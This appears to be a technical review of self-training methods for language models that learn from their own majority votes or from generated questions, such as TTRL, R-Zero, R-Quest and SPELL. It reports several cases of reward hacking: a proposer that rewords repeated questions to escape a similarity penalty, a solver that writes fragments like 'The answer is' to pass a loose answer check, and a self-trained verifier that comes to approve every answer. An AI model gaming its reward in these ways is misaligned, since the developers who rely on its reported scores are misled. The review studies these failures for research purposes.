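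When two answers start close together, the random outcomes of the first few votes determine which one pulls ahead, and the reward then widens the gap. In one simulated example, the answer that began in second place won 30% of the time, and the last lead change usually came long before the question locked in. If each answer has its own parameter, the runner-up's chance of winning depends only on the size of the initial gap relative to the accumulated noise of the votes.

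In a language model, all the answers share parameters, so training that lowers the probability of the eight trailing letters can also lower the probability of one of the two leaders. A formula that ignored this effect fitted the results only if the researchers treated the training steps as 12 to 40 times larger than they were.

Hwang and colleagues therefore measured, before training, how each letter's probability would respond to changes in the parameters, and used this to simulate the race. They judged the forecasts by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). The forecasts scored 0.057 to 0.084 better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes themselves. They ranked questions well by how likely an upset was, but their probabilities were sometimes too high or too low.

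Upsets were more common when a model trained on many questions together. In sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when the model trained on the same questions separately. An upset can also replace a wrong answer with a right one. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions.

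In principle, developers could use such a forecast to reserve a limited number of labels for the questions whose outcome is still open. So far, it has only worked on single-letter answers. A mathematics problem has no fixed list of options, and the model writes a long argument before it answers. However, Hwang and colleagues cite a similar pattern that Lin and colleagues observed in 2026 during ordinary test-time training: for a short period, a minority of the model's answers are still correct, and after that a wrong majority is almost impossible to reverse.

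### Why a batch of wrong votes can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* points out that TTRL raised a model's accuracy above that of its original majority vote. With a majority vote over 64 answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.4% on MATH-500 before training and 85.2% after. Even the average accuracy of its single answers after training was higher than that of the original vote. Training that only amplified the leading answer to each question could not have produced this gain, so the model must have learned something from some questions that helped it with others.

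The paper attributes this to batching. Each update adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch and changes one shared set of parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong pseudo-label has little direct effect on its own question.

The combined effect of the errors depends on whether errors on different questions push the model in the same direction. The sum of 256 errors of equal size is 256 times as large as one error if they all point the same way, but only about 16 times as large if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The gradients from true labels share a direction, probably because similar habits of reasoning help on many problems. In the measurements, this shared part began to dominate once a batch contained a few dozen questions.

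The paper compares the updates using their cosine, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. For a single question, the average cosine between the majority-vote gradient and the true-label gradient was 0.5 to 0.6. After a correction for the random choice of questions, the estimated cosine for a large batch was about 1 on all five Qwen and Llama models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

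An experiment with deliberately wrong rewards supports the explanation. When about 20% of the rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base were changed at random, the estimated cosine stayed at about 1. It fell to 0.29 when the same proportion was changed by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. With about 31% changed this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

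The benefit also appeared on questions outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

This is a serious objection to judging the method one question at a time, but the cosine comparison includes only questions with both right and wrong answers in the group, which was 164 of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base. It leaves out every question that the model got wrong in all its attempts. On those questions, only the vote can produce an update, so the two rewards differ most.

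The training runs were also short. By step 20, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers on all of MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with consensus rewards, and to 84.5% with true labels. The paper tracked the errors over nine steps, in which they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Collapses in other experiments took hundreds of steps, which gives a small shared error much more time to grow. A habit of answering 1 to every question is one such error, because it pushes the model the same way on all of them.

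The explanation therefore fits both the early improvement and the later collapse. It also predicts trouble when a model trains repeatedly on the same questions, because the same errors add up. The runs on 32 questions partly support this prediction. The model's answers to those questions became fixed, but it kept its general ability.

### Why early gains can mislead

The doubt about SRT's early gains applies to TTRL too. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. Since such a reward cannot teach the model which answers are right, the improvement probably comes from abilities or habits the model already had, which almost any training of this kind brings out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* also mentions contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in earlier training.

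This may be why training on 32 questions whose majority answers were wrong could improve a Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024. The gradient explanation is less convincing there, because almost all the labels were wrong and the batch was small. To find out how much the vote contributes, researchers need to compare the result with that of the same model trained on a random reward, and also test models from other families.

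TTRL's gains are not unique to Qwen, though results for Llama models are mixed. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, TTRL raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 51.0%, close to the 51.8% it reached when trained on true labels. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, majority-vote training made the same model worse at mathematics, so the choice of questions and the length of training evidently matter too.

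### Remedies that change who votes

*Co-rewarding* is designed to make a wrong majority harder to form. In one version, the program also asks the model a reworded form of each question and takes a second vote. In the formula that He and colleagues give, an answer earns one point for matching the majority on the original wording and another for matching the majority on the new wording. If a wrong answer wins the first vote and the correct answer wins the second, each earns one point, so the wrong answer loses its advantage.

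Rewording the question helps when a mistake depends on the wording. If the model misunderstands the mathematics, the same wrong answer will probably win both votes and earn two points. A model that answers 1 to everything also earns two points every time, so the incentive to collapse remains.

Another version of *Co-rewarding* takes the pseudo-labels from a *teacher*, a copy of the model whose parameters slowly follow the solver's. A sudden change in the solver cannot immediately change the labels, so a solver that drifts towards one constant answer would earn less reward at first. But the teacher starts with the same mistakes as the solver and eventually picks up the solver's new ones. Slower labels can also produce worse updates. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, labels from a frozen copy of the original model were nearly as accurate as current votes, but the resulting updates contained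 much less of the update that true labels would give. A slow teacher should fall between the frozen copy and current votes.

Yang and colleagues slow the process more directly, by reducing the influence of questions on which the model gives very few different answers. Combined with a vote that takes the model's confidence into account, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 52.3% to 56.5% on AMC, but only from 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME 2024. The penalty can delay agreement, but it applies equally whether the answer agreed on is right or wrong.

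CoVerRL, which Pan and colleagues published in 2026, has the model alternate between generating answers and verifying them. This could keep training from reinforcing wrong answers, because the verifier can reject an answer that won the vote. It works only if the model can recognize mistakes it keeps making. If the verifier's training labels come from the same votes, it could learn to approve the same wrong answers.

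A related experiment by He and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judgments, but then recovered to above 50%. True accuracy rose throughout. Countdown suits this method unusually well because solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. On a long proof or an ambiguous question, checking can be about as hard as solving, and a model's judgments would be less independent of its answers.

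*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* bases the reward on the reasoning before the answer instead. Its method, CoVo, divides each response into steps and measures how likely each candidate answer is after every step. On MMLU, a test covering many subjects, the response's own final answer was the most likely candidate at 82% of the steps on average in correct responses, and at 24% in incorrect ones. CoVo rewards responses that head towards their final answer early and stay with it.

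This distinguishes a sound argument from one that changes direction at the end, which a vote on final answers cannot do. But accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2% on MATH-500 with CoVo and 67.8% with TTRL. The measure could also fail after a collapse. If a model is certain that the answer is 0 before it starts reasoning, 0 will be the most likely answer at every step, and the response will look perfectly consistent.

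## R-Zero: questions with no answer and old questions in new words

SRT and TTRL use questions that people wrote. In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues alternate between training a proposer, which writes the questions, and a solver, which answers them, so the questions can be flawed as well as the answers.

This design partly protects against the collapse seen in SRT. R-Zero trains the solver only on questions that divide its votes, so a solver that answered 1 to everything would soon have no questions left to train on. But hard questions and invalid ones can both divide the votes, and R-Zero rewards both equally.

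### One round of R-Zero

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. Its prompt asks for a new competition-style problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each question ten times, and the program computes the agreement rate, p. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, minus a penalty for repetition, and it cannot fall below zero.
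2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The task check keeps a question if 3 to 7 of the answers match the pseudo-label.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps with the consensus reward while the proposer stays fixed.

The prompt also tells the proposer to supply the final answer to its own question, but R-Zero makes no use of it.

The repetition penalty uses BLEU, a score devised for grading machine translation. It measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. The program computes BLEU for every pair of questions in a batch, groups questions that overlap heavily into clusters, and subtracts each cluster's share of the batch from its members' rewards. If 10 of 100 questions fall into one cluster, each loses 0.1.

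Huang and colleagues support the target of one half with a bound. The distance between the current solver and the best possible policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant that sets how strongly training favours varied answers. This bound is largest when p is one half. But under a consensus reward, the best possible policy always gives the pseudo-label, so the bound applies only to how far training could move the solver towards its own majority answer.

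Later systems have kept this reward. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reuses the formula and the BLEU penalty, and *Beyond Uncertainty* adds a term for disagreement among several solvers.

### The same reward for a hard question and a broken one

Four invented questions show how the reward and the task check treat different kinds of task. The rewards below leave out the repetition penalty.

| Question | The solver's ten answers | p | Proposer's reward | Enters the training set |
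|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | All ten agree | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| Hard but valid | Five are correct, five contain different mistakes | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Ambiguous, with two readings | Five follow each reading | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Hopeless | All ten differ | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |

The hard question and the ambiguous one both earn the maximum reward, because the reward depends only on p. The pseudo-label for the hard question is correct, and the solver can learn from it. On the ambiguous question, the program has to break a tie, so the solver learns to prefer one of two equally well-supported readings.

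The task check does remove the hopeless question. Huang and colleagues describe the check as an implicit form of quality control for cases like this. They argue that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, or its pseudo-label is unreliable, so removing such questions should improve the training data. But the ambiguous question in the table passes because its answers fall into only two groups.

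*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) prints questions from successive rounds to illustrate how the R-Zero framework produces harder problems over time. A first-round question asks for the smallest whole number n whose square has exactly twice as many divisors as n itself. No such number exists. The divisors of a square come in pairs, except for its square root, so a square always has an odd number of divisors, while twice any whole number is even.

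A fifth-round question defines n as "super-divisible" if dividing a certain number by any divisor of n always leaves a prime remainder. Every n is divisible by 1, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime, so no number qualifies. A third-round question asks when the number of sequences of a certain kind first becomes a multiple of 100, but there are infinitely many such sequences at every length. All three questions look like competition problems, so a solver trained to give numerical answers will still give one.

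### Two or three rounds of improvement, then decline

R-Zero does improve models at first. Huang and colleagues report average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model:

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
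| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Each model's score peaked and then declined, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the decline starts later in larger models. The evidence is weak, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model's second-round peak is only 0.01 points above its first-round score. All three models stayed well above their starting scores throughout these four rounds. In the longer runs of Li, He and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, losing nearly all of its gain. An 8-billion-parameter model fell less, from 54.69 to 53.1.

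Some of the early gain does not depend on a trained proposer. When Huang and colleagues trained the solver on questions from a proposer with no training of its own, the 4-billion-parameter model gained about 2.4 points, a third of the full method's gain. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about 3.5 points, two-thirds of the full method's gain.

Huang and colleagues also measured how often the pseudo-labels were right. They sampled 200 questions after each of the first three rounds with the 4-billion-parameter model and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, as correct. Pseudo-label accuracy was 79% in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A second check of the same model, with Google's Gemini as the judge, gave lower figures of 71.0%, 56.2% and 48.8% for those rounds, and 42.2% for the fourth. The two third-round figures differ by 14 points, so the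 downward trend is more reliable than any single figure.

Both checks also treat the judge's answer as the truth for every question, including questions that have no answer. They therefore can't separate a wrong label on a valid question from any label on an invalid one. The same problem affects the evidence that the questions became harder. The solver from the first round agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first-round questions and 47% of the third-round ones. Harder questions would produce this drop, but so would a larger share of invalid questions.

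Label errors alone do not seem to determine when a model's performance starts to decline. The smallest model started to decline when about 71% of its pseudo-labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until about 49% were right. Huang and colleagues suspect a more general cause, that a model trained on its own output loses variety or amplifies its existing biases.

R-Zero also reports tests in which one part of the system was removed at a time. The full version scored 49.07 in mathematics and 31.15 on general reasoning tests. Both scores fell without the task check, to 47.35 and 26.69, and without the repetition penalty, to 45.76 and 28.73. In another test, a single network played both roles, and its performance peaked after one round. Its pseudo-labels were less accurate than those of the two-model version in every round, and by the third only 32.6% were right,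 compared with 48.8%.

Huang and colleagues take the task check's result as evidence that the check removes ambiguous and badly posed questions. But the check removes easy questions as well as hopeless ones, and removing either kind could explain the improvement. The benchmark scores don't show whether the remaining questions are more likely to be valid.

### The task check makes the mix worse

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), including two of R-Zero's authors, ran R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They sampled 200 questions from each of the first five rounds, before the task check. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, then judged whether each question was valid.

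The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the task check, only 27.64% were valid, so nearly three-quarters of the questions available for training the solver had no determinate answer.

These percentages imply that the task check favoured invalid questions. Let a be the share of valid questions that passed and b the share of invalid ones. The valid share after the check is then

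0.395a / (0.395a + 0.605b) = 0.2764,

which gives a/b ≈ 0.585. A valid question was only about 0.585 times as likely to pass as an invalid one. If the filtered questions came from the same sample of 200, only one set of whole numbers fits the reported percentages: the check kept 34 of 79 valid questions and 89 of 121 invalid ones, or 43% and 74%.

This contradicts the claim that the task check improves the quality of the data, at least in the fifth round. The check's two limits probably explain why. The lower limit removes questions on which the solver's answers vary widely, and many of these may be invalid, as Huang and colleagues expected. The upper limit removes questions on which the answers mostly agree, and these are more likely to be valid questions that the solver can answer. If the upper limit removes more valid questions than the lower limit removes invalid ones, the mix of questions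 gets worse.

*Questioning the Questions* gives the range for R-Zero's check as 0.3 to 0.8, so a question with eight matching answers would pass. Huang and colleagues describe a limit of seven, which would exclude that question. If valid questions tend to have higher agreement, the stricter limit would reduce their share among the questions that pass even further.

For a later experiment, the researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol classify a larger collection of questions from the solver's training sets over the five rounds. Of 2,240 questions in the final collection, 1,317 were invalid:

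| Problem with the question | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed | 5.5% |
| Other | 0.5% |

More than half of the invalid questions had contradictory conditions or no solution, so a question with two readings is not the typical case. A solver can answer these invalid questions only by overlooking something, and the votes will split if different attempts overlook different things. R-Zero's training does nothing to discourage the solver from answering them. Even when instructed to return INVALID for a flawed question, R-Zero's solver rejected only 10% to 26% of the invalid questions in a test set, depending on the round.

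The share of invalid questions does not explain the whole decline. By the tenth round, 49.0% of R-Zero's questions were valid, more than in the fifth, yet its mathematics score had fallen to 34.60. The solver's majority answer was correct on only 2.06% of the valid questions, counting missing answers and unresolved cases as wrong. Repairing or removing the invalid questions at that stage would therefore have left the solver with valid questions but almost no correct labels.

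### Repairing the questions

To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li, Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. In the original version, 766 questions were valid and 507 were invalid. The second version had the same valid questions, but GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. It was told to keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible.

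The two models scored about the same early in training and then diverged. The one trained on the repaired questions finished with an average of 49.91 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the one trained on the original questions. The base model scored 46.17 in the same paper, so training on the original questions ended with almost no gain.

This is the most direct evidence that invalid questions contribute to the decline, because the number of questions and most of their content stayed the same. It does not isolate validity completely, since a much stronger model wrote the repaired versions, which may also be clearer or more instructive than anything the proposer could write. Training a third model on the 766 valid questions alone would show how much of the difference comes from removing bad questions and how much from adding good ones. About 40% of the original set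 was invalid, compared with 72% of R-Zero's filtered questions by the fifth round, so the experiment may understate the harm at that stage.

### Old questions in new words

A valid question can still be of little use if the solver has already trained on many versions of it. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 filtered questions from R-Zero's fifth round into types. Two questions belonged to the same type if they had essentially the same mathematical setup and asked for the same kind of result. A shared topic or method was not enough. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample.

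R-Zero penalizes repeated questions, but it detects them by word overlap, which is a poor measure of whether two questions are the same. BLEU clustering split the largest question type into 22 clusters. Two questions in different clusters described the same sequence and asked for the same calculation, with different wording and numbering of the terms.

The split matters because the penalty grows with cluster size. The three largest types together contain 119 questions, so the largest has at least 40. In a batch like this sample, 40 questions in one cluster would each lose 0.2 from their reward. If the same 40 questions were spread evenly over 22 clusters, each would lose about 0.009. A proposer can therefore reuse a successful question with almost no penalty by rewording it.

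The penalty would be fairly weak even if similarity were measured perfectly. If one type of question fills a fifth of the batch, each question of that type loses only 0.2, so one that splits the solver's answers evenly still earns 0.8. To earn more, the proposer would have to find a new type that splits the answers almost as evenly.

In a second analysis, the share of training questions in the five largest types rose from 17.0% in the first round to 69.0% in the fifth. The researchers averaged over three random orderings of the questions because the order can affect how the judge sorts them.

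Li, He and colleagues independently found the same problem, which they call a *diversity illusion*. They compared R-Zero's questions by the steps needed to solve them and found that the questions became more similar during training, both within a round and compared with earlier rounds, even though the repetition penalty fell. A lower penalty would normally mean more varied questions. This fits the definition of reward hacking, since the proposer reduced the measured repetition while the real repetition increased.

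They blame the penalty for comparing words instead of solution methods and for covering only the current batch, which lets the proposer return to an old question in a later round without being penalized. To measure how often questions returned, they compared each new question with its three closest matches from earlier rounds and asked GPT-4o whether it was a duplicate. The share of duplicates in R-Zero rose from 71% to 84%.

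Those two percentages depend on a very broad definition of a duplicate. GPT-4o was told to call two problems duplicates if they used the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Many ordinary textbook exercises would count as duplicates under that definition, so the increase is better evidence than either percentage alone. Li, Huang and colleagues used a narrower definition, which makes their figure of 59.5% more striking.

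### Two methods that remember old questions

*R-Diverse* changes both features. A separate 7-billion-parameter model turns each question into a short Python program that would solve it, and replaces names such as "apples" with neutral variables. A second model converts the program into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that programs with similar steps get similar embeddings. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits should then count as a close match for one about cars and wheels.

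The system stores these embeddings from every round. The proposer loses reward if a new question is too similar to any stored question or to the collection as a whole. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training data to keep it from forgetting earlier skills.

With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model's average math score rose in all five rounds, from 42.58 to 52.59. The best score was 49.62 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.50 without the comparison of solution methods. The share of questions that GPT-4o classified as duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

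*R-Diverse* does not check whether a question has an answer. The model that writes the programs is instructed to infer what a flawed question probably meant instead of pointing out the flaw. In one example from the instructions, a garbled problem asks for a velocity and gives a distance, a voltage and a time, and the model is supposed to ignore the voltage and divide distance by time. This is sensible for comparing questions, but it lets a flawed question count as new and useful.

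*OCNR* (2026) also compares new questions with old ones. It trains a small detector that uses the solver's internal representations to recognize problems similar to those the solver has already trained on. The proposer gets a smaller reward for questions the detector flags as familiar. The paper attributes R-Zero-style decline to a drift towards familiar problems, and reports that the detector lets models improve for more rounds.

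### A solver that can reject a question

Li, Huang and colleagues propose R-Quest, a method for handling both invalid and repeated questions. It starts by training the solver to recognize invalid ones. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled questions from R-Zero's training sets as valid or invalid and supplied answers to the valid ones. The solver then trained for 15 steps on 1,943 of these questions. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and usually 0 for other mistakes.

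After that, the solver checks every new question before answering it. It attempts the question nine times and can return INVALID instead of an answer. If more than half of the attempts return INVALID, the proposer gets a negative reward equal to one half minus that share, so seven out of nine gives about −0.28. Otherwise, the solver answers the question ten more times, and the proposer's reward is the smaller of p and 1 − p. This reward still peaks when p is one half, so R-Quest keeps R-Zero's target and adds a test that the ambiguous question in the earlier table would have to pass.

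A frozen copy of the base model checks for repetition. It compares each new question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch, and a single match reduces the proposer's reward to zero. If one type of question makes up a share q of the batch, a question of that type has about a (1 − q)⁸ chance of avoiding a match. This chance is 43% when the type fills a tenth of the batch and 17% when it fills a fifth. Under R-Zero's penalty, a type that fills a fifth of the batch keeps at least 80% of the maximum reward.

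The solver then trains on questions that pass both the validity check and R-Zero's usual limits on agreement. One-tenth of its training data in each round comes from the original labelled set, so that it keeps its ability to reject broken questions.

### Ten rounds of training

Over ten rounds with the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's score peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth, well below the base model's 46.17. R-Quest avoided this decline. It scored above R-Zero's peak in every round and reached its best score, 51.92, in the tenth. Most of its gain came in the first five rounds, when its best score was 51.64.

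R-Quest's questions also stayed mostly valid. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted 88.0% of them in the first round and between 94.5% and 97.5% from the fourth round on. In the tenth round, the majority answer was right on 54.69% of the valid questions, compared with 2.06% for R-Zero. R-Quest's five largest question types made up 24.0% of its training questions in the fifth round, compared with 69.0% for R-Zero.

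The researchers removed each part of the method and recorded the best mathematics score within five rounds:

| Version | Best average in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Full R-Quest | 51.64 |
| Without the repetition check | 51.02 |
| Without the validity check | 50.27 |
| With a validity judge that never changes | 49.93 |
| Without either check (R-Zero) | 49.10 |

The differences were small over five rounds, but the validity check mattered much more over ten. The model collapsed in the later rounds without it, while removing the repetition check caused a milder decline that left the model above its starting score. Invalid questions therefore appear to do more harm than repeated ones in long runs.

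Training with a fixed judge gave results a third of a point lower in mathematics than training with no validity check, but better results in programming and general reasoning. The researchers conclude that the judge has to keep learning. One possible reason is that a proposer can gradually learn which broken questions a fixed judge accepts. But the difference in mathematics is small and may be noise.

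A stricter repetition check, in which the base model compared each question with 16 others instead of 8, made the questions more varied, but the solver scored lower in all five rounds. The researchers suspect that this check also removed harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver could still have learned from.

The validity check makes many mistakes. On 297 questions held out from training, the tenth-round solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.93%, which implies that it accepted only 59.5% of the valid ones. The check probably discards some useful questions, but a proposer can write more. Accepting an invalid question is worse, because the solver then trains on a false label.

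### How much rests on stronger models

R-Quest relies partly on labels from a stronger model, so it does not learn entirely from its own output. Its starting solver learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's judgments and answers, and it reviews some of them in every round, though the researchers use no stronger model after that initial stage. Other systems get outside information in different ways. Yu and colleagues show the proposer examples written by people, and systems that generate programming tasks can run a program to check whether a task works. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) concludes that strictly filtering the tasks does more for stability than the choice of reward.

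Extra training on good labels directly accounts for only a little of R-Quest's gain. After the initial stage, before training on any self-generated questions, the model scored 47.07, less than a point above the base model. The larger effect came later, when the solver used what it had learned to reject new questions.

GPT-5.6-Sol also did the auditing, which involved judging whether R-Zero's questions were valid, repairing the broken ones, sorting the questions into types and supplying the reference answers. It then approved more than 94% of R-Quest's questions, but it was applying a standard it had taught the solver, so some of that figure may reflect judgment the two models share, including shared mistakes. The benchmark scores do not have this problem, because the benchmarks come with their own answers.

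The judge may also have called some hard questions invalid. Under the instructions for labelling the training set, a question was valid only if it was self-contained and solvable and had a single answer that a program could grade. Open-ended questions were invalid, as were any the judge could not assess reliably. If the audit used the same standard, rising difficulty could explain part of the increase in invalid questions. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because so many of the labelled questions were contradictory or had no solution. A human check of a few hundred questions would provide better evidence.

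Comparisons between papers need care as well, because the same base model has different starting scores. These are the averages for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | As reported in *R-Diverse* | As reported in *Questioning the Questions* |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.58 | 46.17 |
| R-Zero, best round | 49.07 | 49.10 |
| OCNR, best round | not tested | 49.57 |
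| R-Diverse, best round | 52.59 | 49.82 |
| R-Quest, best of five rounds | not tested | 51.64 |

R-Zero's final scores are nearly identical in the two papers, but its gain is 6.49 points in one and 2.93 in the other because the base scores differ. More than half of that difference comes from one benchmark, Minerva, on which the untrained model scored 38.24 in one paper and 51.84 in the other. The model was the same, so the gap must come from how each team ran the test or graded the answers. Part of R-Zero's apparent improvement may therefore be better formatting, as in the control experiment of Chen and colleagues.

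R-Diverse's advantage over R-Zero also shrinks, from 3.52 points in its own paper to 0.72 in the tests by Li, Huang and colleagues. They built their version of R-Diverse from the published description, so they may have missed details that matter. Differences of one or two points between these methods are too small to rank them with confidence. The ten-round comparison is more reliable, because one team tested both methods in the same way and R-Quest finished 17.32 points ahead.

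## SPELL and similar systems: trivial questions and a grader that agrees with itself

R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's votes split evenly, and it increasingly writes questions that have no answer. A proposer whose reward rose with agreement would instead have an incentive to write trivial questions such as 1 + 1.

Researchers do not seem to have tested this prediction by rewarding a proposer for agreement alone. It rests on the incentive and on what happened in systems with other rewards. The closest evidence is a brief report in *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) that the proposer tended to write similar, trivial questions about the same document until the researchers gave it a memory of its earlier ones.

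### One model in three roles

SPELL trains a model to answer questions about long documents. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so voting by counting identical answers would work poorly. Yang and colleagues therefore have one model write the questions, answer them and, as the *verifier*, judge the answers.

1. The proposer reads five documents from a larger set and writes a question with a short reference answer.
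2. The solver tries the question without the documents. If it succeeds, the program discards the question and penalizes the proposer.
3. The solver reads the whole set, including documents the proposer did not see, and answers eight times.
4. The verifier compares each answer with the reference eight times. It accepts the answer if at least five of the eight verdicts are favourable.
5. An answer earns 1 if the verifier accepts it or if the text of the reference appears in it. The proposer earns the most when half of the eight answers succeed. The verifier earns a reward for each verdict that matches its own majority.

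The verifier is rewarded for agreement among its own verdicts. The solver has to match a reference answer that the same model wrote and no outside source confirms. That reference is still more trustworthy than a guess, because the proposer can find the answer in the documents.

The method works on average. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 38.2 to 47.2 on a set of long-document benchmarks. The same model reached 45.9 when it trained instead on a fixed set of questions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Yang and colleagues also report gains for eleven other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

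They describe three kinds of reward hacking from exploratory runs, without counts or training curves, so it is unclear how common the failures were. Separately, they removed parts of the finished system one at a time from the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPELL | 47.2 |
| Verifier never trained | 46.8 |
| One verdict per answer instead of eight | 46.6 |
| Without the test for questions answerable without documents | 46.2 |
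| Verifier trained on its own majority, with no outside check | 45.7 |
| Without the memory of earlier questions | 44.3 |
| Without the verifier | 44.0 |
| Proposer never trained | 42.6 |
| Model before training | 38.2 |

### Trivial questions about the same document

Yang and colleagues say the proposer wrote trivial questions because these maximized the solver's success rate, but their published reward is 0 for a question the solver gets right every time. They do not say which reward the proposer earned in the exploratory runs. If it rose with the success rate, trivial questions are what we would expect. Otherwise, the proposer may have kept asking similar questions because it had no record of the ones it had already asked.

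The published reward is a bell curve, exp(−18(s − 0.5)²), where s is the share of answers that succeed. The table compares it, for eight attempts, with the two rewards described earlier and a hypothetical reward equal to the agreement rate. The first column counts successes for SPELL and answers that match the majority for the others.

| Attempts that succeed or agree | Agreement rate alone | Chen and colleagues | R-Zero | SPELL |
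|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three real rewards are zero for a trivial question. For questions that are easy but not trivial, SPELL's reward is the lowest. When Yang and colleagues made the bell curve 50% wider, so that a question the solver succeeded on in seven of eight attempts received a reward of 0.32, the average score fell to 45.7. The wider curve also gives a higher reward to questions that the solver nearly always fails, so the easy questions may not have caused the drop.

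SPELL's main remedy for repetition is a memory of the three most recent questions that earned the proposer a positive reward, along with their answers and documents. SPELL prompts the proposer to write something new and harder. Removing the memory lowered performance by 2.9 points. But each stored question comes with its own documents, so a proposer with a full memory can read up to 20 documents instead of five. The drop could come from reading fewer documents as much as from repeating questions.

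Yang and colleagues also tracked difficulty by having a stronger model attempt the questions and another model grade its answers. Difficulty rose under the full system, stayed level when the proposer was not trained, and became erratic without the memory. A proposer that had settled on trivial questions should have produced low difficulty throughout, so the controlled run without the memory does not clearly reproduce the failure seen in the exploratory runs. They also did not count near-identical questions, as the later studies of R-Zero did, and their measure makes a question with a wrong reference answer look difficult.

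The test without documents guards against easy questions that the model can answer from general knowledge, but not against those whose answer appears in a single sentence of the text. Only the success rate can lower the reward for writing the second kind.

### A fragment of the answer

The second failure came from comparing answers too loosely. In some exploratory runs, a response earned a reward if it was a fragment of the reference answer, so the solver learned to write short phrases such as "The answer is", which pass whenever the reference contains them. As in the SRT collapse, one response worked for many questions, but here the reward came from a faulty text comparison.

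Yang and colleagues reversed the comparison, so that the complete reference has to appear in the response. They give no figures with and without this change. A solver could still game the stricter rule by listing every number in a financial report, since the list would contain the right one. They do not report that the solver did this, but some of their tests might have missed it, because those tests also accept any response that contains the reference. Listing extra answers cannot explain the whole gain, because the 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 29.0 to 33.2, on a multiple-choice benchmark that uses ordinary accuracy.

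### A verifier trained on its own verdicts

The third failure most resembles the collapses under a majority vote. When the verifier learned only from the majority of its own verdicts, its errors accumulated until it labelled every answer correct. Giving the same verdict every time earns the full consensus reward, just as giving the same answer every time does.

The verifier would have earned the same reward by labelling every answer incorrect, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why it drifted towards approval. One possible reason is that the solver learns to write answers the verifier accepts. Majority votes to approve then become more common, and training the verifier to match them makes it more likely to approve any answer.

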